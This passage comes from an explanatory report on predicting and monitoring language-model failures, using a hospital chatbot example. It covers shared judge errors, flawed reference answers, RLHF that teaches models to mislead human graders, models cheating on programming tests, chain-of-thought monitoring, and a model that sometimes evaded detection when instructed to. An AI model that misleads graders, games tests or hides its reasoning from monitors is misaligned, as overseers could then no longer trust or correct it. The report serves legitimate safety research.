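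Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others. Each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the wrong answers they shared as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among judges that had to pick the better of two responses. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much independent evidence as

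n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges with unrelated errors. A panel of ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so it was worth about 3.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

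These judges had no reference answer. A judge that only has to compare a reply with a correct reference relies less on its own beliefs, so it should share fewer errors with the predictor. Santilli and colleagues make a similar point but still warn against using the same model as both judge and predictor.

Models may share errors partly because they learn from similar text. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small models on invented biographies in which a person's surname often, but not always, determined facts such as their birthplace. The stronger this link, the worse both confidence scores and probes became at detecting the models' errors. A judge that had learned the same association would probably accept the same wrong birthplace, though the experiment did not involve judges.

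Many results can now depend on one model's labels. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 error detectors on 17 datasets, with all the labels provided by GPT-4o mini. Using a single labeler makes the detectors easier to compare, but any bias in that model could affect every dataset.

### Wrong reference answers

A good judge will still produce wrong labels if the reference solution is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, with solutions from the experts who contributed them. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at first appeared to have failed several of them. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found that all but one of these apparent failures came from subtle errors in the reference solutions. After those errors were corrected, Astra had solved 49 of the 50.

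Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 2% of reference answers are wrong, and the marking program rejects every right answer that conflicts with them. Only about 3% of the recorded failures would be false for a model that is right 60% of the time, but about half would be false for a model that is right 98% of the time. In the second case, a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.65, even if the labeling errors were unrelated to its scores.

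Wrong reference answers can also inflate a predictor's score. If a reference answer repeats a textbook's mistake and the predictor learned from the same textbook, it will reject the right answer and be scored as correct. The same reference penalizes a predictor that works out the right answer for itself.

Rechecking only the apparent failures can miss cases in which the model and the reference give the same wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues chose numerical answers that nobody could easily guess, so a model is unlikely to match one by luck. But some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so an expert and a model could have made the same error.

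### Predictors that don't read the answer

A predictor that reads only the question may still be able to estimate the answer's length. Suppose the 50 short answers in the earlier example were all replies to questions beginning "Can I", and the 50 long ones to questions beginning "How should I". The chatbot is right 60% of the time on both kinds. A predictor that used only those opening words would have an AUROC of 0.86 with the word-overlap labels, the same as the predictor that favored short answers.

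Activations recorded before the answer can cause the same problem if they reflect how long the answer will be. Activations recorded after the answer may correlate strongly with its length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

A predictor that uses activations can still outperform one that reads only text when the labels have been carefully checked. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, studied an AI agent that sometimes invents details, such as booking a flight for a date the user never gave, and had a person verify the test labels. A predictor that used the agent's activations had an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.915 for a language model of similar size that read only the text. On unfamiliar tasks, the scores were 0.925 and 0.884. With a second agent on unfamiliar tasks, the activation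 predictor still scored higher, but the gap was smaller, at 0.649 to 0.630.

Incomplete or wrong reference answers affect all these predictors when the mistakes cluster in one kind of question, as they do in the ParaRel questions about people's fields of work. A predictor and a judge can also make the same mistake. A language model that reads only the question may rate it easy because it has high confidence in a wrong answer, which the judge then marks right.

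When a test pairs every question with a right and a wrong answer, as the financial dataset does, a predictor that reads only the question can't benefit from differences in length between the two answers.

### Re-marking the answers

The most direct check is to have people re-mark a random sample of the answers without seeing the predictor's estimates. The developer then scores this predictor and another one on the sample, using both sets of labels. If the first predictor's AUROC falls sharply under the human labels while the other's rises, the original labels probably favoured the first.

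The sample has to include answers on which the judge and the predictor agree. In the example with one model in both roles, they never disagree, so reviewing only the disagreements would find nothing. A pharmacist who checked a random 40 of the 80 accepted replies would expect to find five of the ten hidden errors.

People marking answers also need permission to question the reference. Santilli and colleagues told their markers to judge only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge or looking anything up. Those instructions were fair for testing the marking methods, but they could not have caught a wrong reference. The hospital should have its pharmacist look up the answer instead.

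A second automatic judge is cheaper, and Agnimo and colleagues tried one. On long answers, the new judge found fewer errors than the first, but the comparison between confidence measures hardly changed. This suggests that the comparison doesn't depend on quirks of the first judge, but errors that both judges make could still affect it.

A very different judge is more likely to expose shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between the leading commercial models and the small open ones. Adding the small models to a panel of six commercial ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the judges' shared errors before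 choosing how to combine their votes.

Models with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of those errors may reflect disagreement among the human markers. For calculations, a program that compares numbers avoids the problem if it has the right number to compare with, which is why Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers instead of using an AI judge.

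## Can the model or its developer game the predictor?

A failure predictor can do well in a test and then get worse because someone benefits from a favorable estimate. Three parties can affect what the hospital's predictor reads: the patient who writes the question, the chatbot that answers it, and the developer that trains the chatbot. None of them has to intend deception. If the developer rewards replies that the predictor accepts, training can make the chatbot's wrong replies more likely to be accepted.

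| What the predictor reads | Patient | Chatbot, on one question | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can reword it in seconds | No influence | Can choose the test questions |
| Past record | Almost no influence | No influence | Can choose which results to report |
| Activations before the answer | Can change them by rewording | Produces them, but doesn't choose them as it chooses words | Can change them by retraining |
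| Reasoning text | Can change it by rewording | Writes it | Can change it by retraining |
| Answer | Can change it by rewording | Writes it | Rewards it directly in training |
| Repeated answers | Can change them by rewording | Writes them all | Can make them agree by lowering the temperature |

The patient's method takes the least effort. The hospital's simple assessor uses only the level of medical knowledge a question requires and the number of drugs it mentions. A level-2 question that mentions three drugs gets an estimate of 0.71 and goes to the nurse. If a patient who doesn't want to wait replaces two of the drug names with "my heart pills", the assessor counts one drug and the estimate rises to 0.87. The chatbot then answers the question, although it has less information than the original wording gave it.

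The chatbot can't change the question, so it can't affect an estimate based only on the question. The manipulation argument for *PredictaBoard*'s rule is correct on this point. But the assessor learned from the chatbot's earlier answers, so a chatbot that behaves differently in tests than in use would mislead it too.

Reasoning text, often called the *chain of thought* (CoT), falls between activations and answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training normally rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to that answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training would penalise in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

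### Selecting replies by their score

Using a predictor to measure a chatbot is different from using it to choose the chatbot's replies or train it. Suppose the chatbot always gets the same 60 of 100 questions right and the other 40 wrong. The predictor accepts 90% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones, and its mistakes on different drafts are independent. The hospital lets the chatbot keep writing new drafts until one passes or it reaches a limit.

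| Drafts allowed | Right replies released | Wrong replies released | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| 3 | 60 | 11 | 15% |
| 10 | 60 | 26 | 30% |

The predictor is equally accurate in every row. With ten drafts, each hard question has a 65% chance of producing at least one wrong draft that the predictor accepts. The hospital would see acceptances rise from 58 to 86 and might conclude that the chatbot had improved greatly, although it gave only six more correct replies.

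Training the model on the predictor's score can make this worse. If the developer rewards drafts that the predictor accepts, the features that got wrong drafts accepted become more common in the model's output, and eventually a wrong first draft may pass.

If a model writes ten drafts for one input, an input-only predictor gives them all the same estimate, so selecting among them can't exploit the predictor. This also holds for a probe that reads activations from before the first word of the response, as long as the model's weights don't change.

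Selecting the best result also exaggerates scores when the results differ only by chance. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot, each version's predictor has a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.76 on average, but the predictor that earned it will score about 0.70 on new questions.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in OpenAI's tests of whether a monitor can tell that a hint changed a model's answer. The tests keep only questions on which the hint seems to have had an effect, and some of those effects are noise. The researchers now draw 30 answers with the hint and 30 without, use 60% of them to choose the questions, and score the monitor on the rest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, adopts the same two-stage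 procedure.

Fresh samples correct for luck but not for a real weakness in the predictor. If the hospital repeated the ten-draft procedure on new questions, the predictor would again accept about 86 replies, and 30% of those would be wrong. The hospital would need correctness labels to detect the problem.

### Training on human approval

Training can similarly exploit the weaknesses of people who judge answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Collecting ratings is expensive, so the reward usually comes from an automatic imitation of human judgement.

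The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They tried two rewards for the reading model, one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and one based on judgements specific to this task. They rewarded the programming model when a program passed its two simplest tests. People then judged the models' answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

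| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The judges spent at least as long on the later answers, so laziness on their part can't explain it either. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to be the main cause.

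These models are small and old by current standards, and the judges had little time. A pharmacist who can look up the answer should be harder to mislead. But a predictor trained on quick human ratings may learn to accept the same persuasive errors, and both of the hospital's checks would then be vulnerable to them.

Wen and colleagues adapted a type of activation probe that had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model's programs with an AUROC of 0.993. But it did little better than guessing on the incorrect programs that ordinary training had produced in this experiment. A probe trained on the tested model's own graded answers might have done better.

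Later findings are mixed on whether a model's explanations help people or programs judge it. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people given explanations written by language models couldn't reliably judge whether a statement was correct.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its next one. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five predictor models then guessed what it would say about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

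(accuracy with − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.3. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

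The experiment did not reward models for convincing the predictors. Its results support letting a predictor read explanations that a model had no incentive to adapt, but provide little evidence about explanations from a model trained to convince a predictor.

### What should a monitor read?

A monitor looks for harmful or unwanted behaviour. The developer has to choose whether it reads the model's actions, its reasoning text, its activations or some combination. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) compared a monitor that read only the model's reasoning, one that read only its actions and final answer, and one that read everything the model wrote. "Actions" here include tool use, such as running a program.

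In one of their tests, a model diagnoses a patient from medical records, and some runs include the patient's own opinion about the diagnosis. The monitor has to tell whether that opinion influenced the model. In another test, the model faces a programming task it can't complete honestly, so if the program passes its tests, the model must have cheated.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The monitor that read only reasoning did much better than the one that read only actions, and the one that read everything generally did best. Longer reasoning tended to be more informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found actions much less informative than reasoning,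 in a different kind of model.

How much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Astra usually wrote less reasoning and often left out evidence needed for monitoring. Its actions and answers were more informative than Sol's, but a monitor that read everything still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

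The test with the patient's opinion shows why a monitor benefits from reading both the reasoning and the final answer. Astra's reasoning often made a seemingly independent case for the diagnosis even when the patient's opinion had shifted its answers. But its final answers cited that opinion more often than Sol's did, which a monitor reading only the reasoning would have missed.

Astra can also control its reasoning text much better than Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models problems with instructions on how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Earlier OpenAI research found that reasoning models struggled to do this and concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

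The more control a model has over this text, the less a monitor can rely on the text being a by-product of solving the problem, although following an instruction about lowercase letters isn't the same as hiding an error. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, though in ordinary evaluations it respected safety restrictions more often than Sol did.

OpenAI's deployed monitor uses the reasoning, actions and outputs together, and the company is investigating activations as another source. Combining the reasoning, actions and outputs is the sensible default for a hospital, since neither the reasoning nor the answer was reliably more informative than the other for Astra.

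### Keeping rewards away from the reasoning

A developer can keep reasoning text useful for prediction by not rewarding the text directly. Guan and colleagues state that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on reasoning text, because models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it.

It is hard to consistently keep a model's reasoning hidden from the graders used in training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case in which OpenAI accidentally exposed the reasoning of several models to its automatic graders. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to the review, Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

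OpenAI found that the graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and that the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely. It estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

The remaining concern is rare behaviour. Suppose a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and received a lower reward each time. That is only 15 in every million attempts overall, but a very large training run could include enough of them to teach the model not to mention the goal, and a general monitorability score might not change.

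Avoiding direct rewards may not be enough either. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra's control over its reasoning text increased during training. The company is still investigating why.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose training a model to write more informative reasoning without using any monitor's verdict. If X is the question, Z the reasoning and O the output, they reward a high value of

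I(O; Z | X)

which is how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the question does. A second term in the objective limits changes in which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, to discourage the model from inventing a private code.

They tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, after training it to reason more briefly. Its average score from an AI judge for complete, readable reasoning on hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. When applied to models whose reasoning hadn't been degraded, it also helped both activation probes and monitors that read the reasoning predict unsafe behaviour better.

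The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. But Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a training objective can't guarantee that the model won't manipulate its reasoning.

### A model that always fails

A developer can also game the measure of predictability, since a chatbot that always fails is perfectly predictable. Few developers would sell such a chatbot, but one that always fails on some kinds of tasks is more plausible.

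In the earlier example of 800 marked questions, the chatbot answers 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half correctly. The predictor knows only whether a question is easy or hard. The developer now trains the chatbot to reply "I don't know" to every hard question, and that reply counts as a wrong answer.

| Chatbot | Accuracy | Brier score | Questions accepted at 10% error | Area under the accuracy-rejection curve |
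|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0.15 | 50% | 0.81 |
| Fails every hard question | 45% | 0.045 | 50% | 0.76 |
| Fails every question | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The Brier score improves by more than two-thirds because the chatbot gives 120 fewer right answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues rank pairs by the accuracy-rejection curve, which avoids rewarding this. In this example, the area under the curve, which averages accuracy over every possible share of refused questions, falls from 0.81 to 0.76 if questions within each half are refused in random order.

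The share of questions accepted at 10% error stays the same, because the hospital would have sent the hard questions to the nurse anyway. The change does this hospital no harm, and may even make patients safer if someone forgets to apply the threshold. But a user with no nurse loses a quarter of the right answers. Whether the developer has gamed the score therefore depends on which answers the user needed.

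Scoring the pair doesn't stop a developer from choosing convenient test questions. Adding thousands of questions about opening hours to the test would raise the chatbot's accuracy and make its failures easier to predict, without making it better at answering questions about drugs. *PredictaBoard* prevents this by giving every pair the same test questions. A hospital can do this too, by testing every chatbot on the same set of questions from its own patients.

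### Secrecy and held-out predictors

One defense against gaming is to keep the predictor secret. This only partly stops patients, because a patient learns something about the predictor each time the nurse answers instead of the chatbot. Someone who rewords a question often enough may get it past the predictor by luck, as the chatbot did with its ten drafts. The hospital can group a patient's rewordings together and use the lowest estimate, but this sends more questions to the nurse.

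Keeping a predictor secret protects less against gaming that a model learns in training. In a study by Wen and colleagues, training made models better at misleading human judges who took no part in that training. The programming reward used only two simple tests per program, yet after training, wrong programs often passed new tests that the judges wrote. So a model can learn to exploit a hidden judge if the reward it trains on shares the judge's weaknesses.

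Keeping the predictor secret also keeps out people who could find its faults. If the hospital's predictor just favours short answers, an outside researcher with access to it could discover that in an afternoon.

Another defense is to train or select with one predictor and check the result with a second, held-out one. In the ten-draft example, the first predictor accepts 60 right replies and 26 wrong ones. A second predictor with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would accept 54 of those right replies and about three of the wrong ones, lowering the error rate from 30% to 5%. If the second predictor made the same errors as the first, it would accept all 26 wrong replies and the error rate would stay at 30%.

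Real predictors are likely to fall somewhere in between, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies often make the same errors. The hospital should therefore choose a second predictor that works differently from the first, for instance by pairing one that reads answers with one that reads only questions. It also has to limit how often the developer sees the second predictor's scores, because a developer who tests 20 versions against that predictor and keeps the best is using it to select the model.

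Correctness labels are the only check that persuasive wording can't influence, provided that whoever assigns them looks up the answer. After each update to the chatbot, the hospital could have its pharmacist label a random sample of released replies as correct or incorrect, and withhold those labels from the developer until the next version is final.

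## What access, timing and cost does each choice involve?

A developer can record everything its own model computes. A hospital that rents the same model through a paid interface gets much less, and an outside auditor or regulator gets what the developer agrees or is legally required to share. Most people therefore cannot build many of the predictors described so far for a leading commercial model.

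### What a paying customer can read

As of late 2026, a customer can always read the answer but not the full reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show the raw reasoning of its hosted models but provides a summary on request. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw text, and that newer Claude models return a summary only if the customer asks for one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models.

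A summary of a model's reasoning is a weaker source for a predictor than the original text. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, so it may leave out doubts expressed in the original. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not help, because several recent versions can refuse. OpenAI and Google report how many tokens the reasoning took, so a predictor can at least use its length.

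Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. OpenAI's *Changelog* says that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers calling Claude with OpenAI's software, says the field for them is always empty. Google's interface used to return them for some Gemini models, but users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* started getting errors when they requested them from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Without these probabilities, the hospital can't calculate perplexity or the probability of the whole answer.

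It can still send the same question ten times, but it may not be able to set the temperature. Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and recent Claude models reject any value below 1.

Wilson and Akrout (2026) point out in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* that activations are typically available only to someone who hosts the model. A hospital that rents its chatbot could use follow-up questions as a partial substitute. It could instead host a model whose weights are public, though that chatbot might be less capable. The hospital could then record the activations itself. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, it could also read the raw reasoning, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes.

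| User | Token probabilities | Reasoning | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Full text | Yes |
| Business renting a leading model | Not for many newer models | Summary | No |
| Business hosting an open model | Yes | Full text | Yes |
| Outside auditor | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Regulator | By law or agreement | By law or agreement | By law or agreement |

The providers give only partial reasons for withholding the rest. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI deletes stored reasoning from a conversation when a customer switches to another family of models, and describes this as a safeguard against *distillation*, which means training a rival model on another model's output. Hiding the raw text would also guard against distillation, but OpenAI doesn't give that as its reason for hiding it. Sam and colleagues cite research showing that a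 full set of token probabilities can reveal proprietary information about a model.

Some of these limits have been negotiable. According to AWS's *Extended thinking* in early 2026, customers using Claude 4 models through Amazon had to ask their account team for the full reasoning. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned it to everyone.

### What auditors and regulators need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. As far as the public knew, most outside auditors of leading models at the time had only that access and some limited documentation.

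The paper calls this *black-box* access. *White-box* access adds the weights and activations and lets the auditor retrain the model. *Grey-box* access covers anything in between, such as token probabilities. *Outside-the-box* access means information about how the developer built and tested the model, including its training data and internal test results.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box access is not enough. A model accepts so many possible inputs that testing will miss rare failures, such as one that only a secret phrase triggers. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. For example, if the hospital's supplier has put a filter in front of the chatbot, the auditor can't tell whether the chatbot answers warfarin questions correctly or the filter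 is blocking its mistakes.

These are good reasons to want white-box access when looking for hidden faults, but weaker reasons when predicting ordinary errors. Li and colleagues compared error detectors with different levels of access on the same answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the average AUROC was 0.661 for detectors using only text, 0.665 for those using token probabilities and 0.659 for those using activations.

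The activation detectors' scores varied widely around their average, from 0.567 or lower to at least 0.755, while the best text detector scored 0.693. Activations therefore made a better detector possible, but many detectors made poor use of them. Some of the activation detectors were also trained on marked answers, and none of the text detectors were, so access isn't the only difference between the two groups.

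To build an assessor, an auditor needs only the model's score on each test question, which the developer can share without revealing anything about the weights. Outsiders can also learn a lot from a developer's internal findings, as Redwood Research did when it reviewed OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning text.

A regulator can require such disclosure. Casper and colleagues mention a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers of certain models to share test results with the government. A regulator has a stronger case for seeing a model's internals when it must explain why a system harmed someone, because an explanation inferred from inputs and outputs may not match what the model computed.

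### Before, during or after the run

Suppose the hospital turns its chatbot into an agent that can renew prescriptions. A predictor that reads only the patient's request can refuse the request before the agent starts, so the hospital doesn't pay for the run and no prescription goes out. But the request doesn't show what the agent will find in the records, such as two patients with the same name.

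A check partway through a task has more information and can still prevent harm, depending on whether the agent waits for the result. With the automatic review that OpenAI added in October 2026, the agent waits while a model approves or denies its requests to use certain tools. For Astra, OpenAI also runs an asynchronous monitor, which checks for problems while the agent keeps working and can stop the conversation. The agent could therefore send the prescription before the monitor reacts.

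The hospital should therefore make the agent wait for approval before any action that it can't undo. An asynchronous monitor suits a long run of small, reversible steps better, because waiting for approval at each step would be slow.

A check on the finished output is early enough if nobody has acted on the output yet. When the chatbot only drafts replies, the hospital can withhold a bad draft before it harms the patient. But many chatbots display their replies word by word as they write them, so a patient may read wrong advice before the predictor has the whole answer. To prevent this, the hospital would have to hold back each reply until the check finishes, which makes every patient wait longer. A warning that comes after a prescription has reached the pharmacy can only prompt someone to cancel it, which doesn't help if the patient has already taken the drug.

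### When does a check pay for itself?

Suppose a run uses 100 units of compute and a check of the input uses 1. Checking 1,000 tasks then uses 1,000 units, as much as ten runs. If the predictor refuses only runs that would have failed, it saves compute overall once it refuses more than 1% of the runs.

Real predictors also refuse some runs that would have succeeded. Let r be the share of runs that the predictor correctly refuses, s the share that it wrongly refuses, and V the value of a successful run. A wrong refusal saves 100 units but loses V, so the check pays when

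100r > 1 + (V − 100)s

If a success is worth 300 units and the predictor wrongly refuses 2% of the runs, it has to correctly refuse more than 5%. The table shows the totals for 1,000 tasks.

| Correctly refused | Wrongly refused | Run costs saved | Value lost | Cost of checks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
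| 100 | 20 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

In the GPT-3 experiment on reformatting data, the assessor refused about a fifth of the prompts, and GPT-3 would have answered 4.2% of those correctly. Per 1,000 prompts, that is about 192 correct refusals and 8 wrong ones, a net gain of more than 16,000 units at these made-up costs.

Savings were easy to find with GPT-3 because it failed often. A model that succeeds on 98% of tasks fails only 20 times in 1,000, so even a perfect predictor would save just 1,000 units, and five wrong refusals would cancel that saving. If each failure causes harm that costs another 400 units to put right, refusing all 20 tasks saves a further 8,000. For a reliable model, avoiding harm is usually a better reason to check the input than saving on runs.

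Current prices suggest that a 100-to-1 ratio between the cost of a draft and the cost of a check is realistic. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol. The smaller GPT-6 Luna cost a twentieth as much. If Sol reads a 500-token question and writes 3,000 tokens, including its hidden reasoning, the draft costs 3.1 cents. If Luna reads the same question and replies with 20 tokens, the check costs about 1/500 as much as the draft. If Luna first reasons for 1,000 tokens, the check costs about 1/55 as much as the draft.

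Letting Luna also read a 300-token answer adds almost nothing to the price of the check, but the hospital has to pay for the draft first. Three minutes of a nurse's time on a refused question costs $3 at $60 an hour, about 100 times as much as the draft. The hospital would therefore lose money by refusing questions just to save on drafts, though a company whose agents run for hours might save a lot this way.

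Drawing ten answers to measure their agreement would cost about 31 cents. Li and colleagues found that detectors that needed repeated answers consistently took the most computing time. The extra time was easier to justify on reasoning and programming tasks than on question answering, where detectors needing less computation often did as well.

Wilson and Akrout propose a way to detect a made-up answer using the text of that single answer. They turn each token into an embedding and fit two formulas that predict each embedding from the one before it, one on accurate answers and the other on made-up ones. If the formula fitted on made-up answers predicts a new answer better, they flag that answer as made up. They report that this matches or beats methods that need repeated answers or a database. The evidence is thin, because one of their three tests used only 32 biographies, and for some measures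 they reported the score at whichever threshold made it highest.

### Upkeep after an update

Every predictor needs some maintenance when the subject model changes. A probe is the most likely to break, because its weights apply to particular activations in one layer. After retraining, those activations may represent something else, and if the new model's layers are a different size, the old probe won't run.

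An input-only assessor will still run after the model changes, but it will keep predicting the old model's failures. A model can change while keeping its name. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and Luna worse at understanding images, and it advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. An assessor trained before the fix would underestimate the chatbot's chance of correctly reading a photograph of a pill packet.

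OpenAI also offers a name, "chat-latest", that always points to the newest model in ChatGPT. It changed that model in June, August and October 2026. A hospital that used this name would collect marks from several models in a single file. OpenAI recommends its other models for products, but those have successors too. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol only a week after GPT-6 Sol.

Marking answers takes most of the time in an update. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to mark each answer, building a new assessor from 2,000 answers requires 100 hours of marking. Using a reference set of 100 questions, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, requires five hours.

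A system that checks the content of a reply can stay in use after the chatbot is replaced. If it looks up ibuprofen and warfarin in a drug database, its result doesn't depend on which model wrote the reply. The hospital has to keep the database current, but it would have to do that anyway.

The checker's probabilities can still go out of date. Suppose it accepts 90% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones. If the old chatbot was right 60% of the time, 93% of the accepted drafts were right. With a new chatbot that is right 90% of the time, that figure rises to 99%. A hospital that kept the old estimate would send the nurse more questions than it needed to. The new chatbot's errors may also be harder to spot, so the checker might accept more than 10% of them. Marking a few hundred of the new chatbot's drafts would reveal a large change of either kind.

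### Privacy and trade secrets

A predictor that reads patients' questions handles medical information. In the United States, a hospital needs a contract called a business associate agreement before an outside company can process patient records on its behalf. OpenAI lets eligible customers accept one in their account settings. Models from the same company share more errors, so a hospital may want a second company's model to check the chatbot's replies. The hospital then needs a second agreement and has to send the patient's question to both companies.

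The assessor's training file is also sensitive because it consists of old questions and their marks. The hospital can reduce the risk by storing only features, such as the number of drugs in each question, and deleting the text. But then it can't add a new feature later or check for near-duplicates.

Nikolaou and colleagues recovered exact prompts from a model's activations. Anyone who has both the activations and the model's weights may be able to recover a patient's question in the same way. The hospital should therefore protect stored activations as carefully as it protects the text.

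The developer has its own secrets to protect, above all the weights. Casper and colleagues describe *de facto white-box* access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy its weights. They also suggest having auditors work at secure sites on the developer's premises, and using legal agreements like those that govern audits in other industries.

The same idea could work for a paying customer such as the hospital. The hospital could send its marked questions to the supplier, which would train a probe on its own computers and return one probability with each answer. The hospital would never handle the activations, and the supplier would reveal very little about its model. But the supplier would control both the chatbot and the predictor, so the hospital would need to withhold some marked questions to test whether the probabilities were right.
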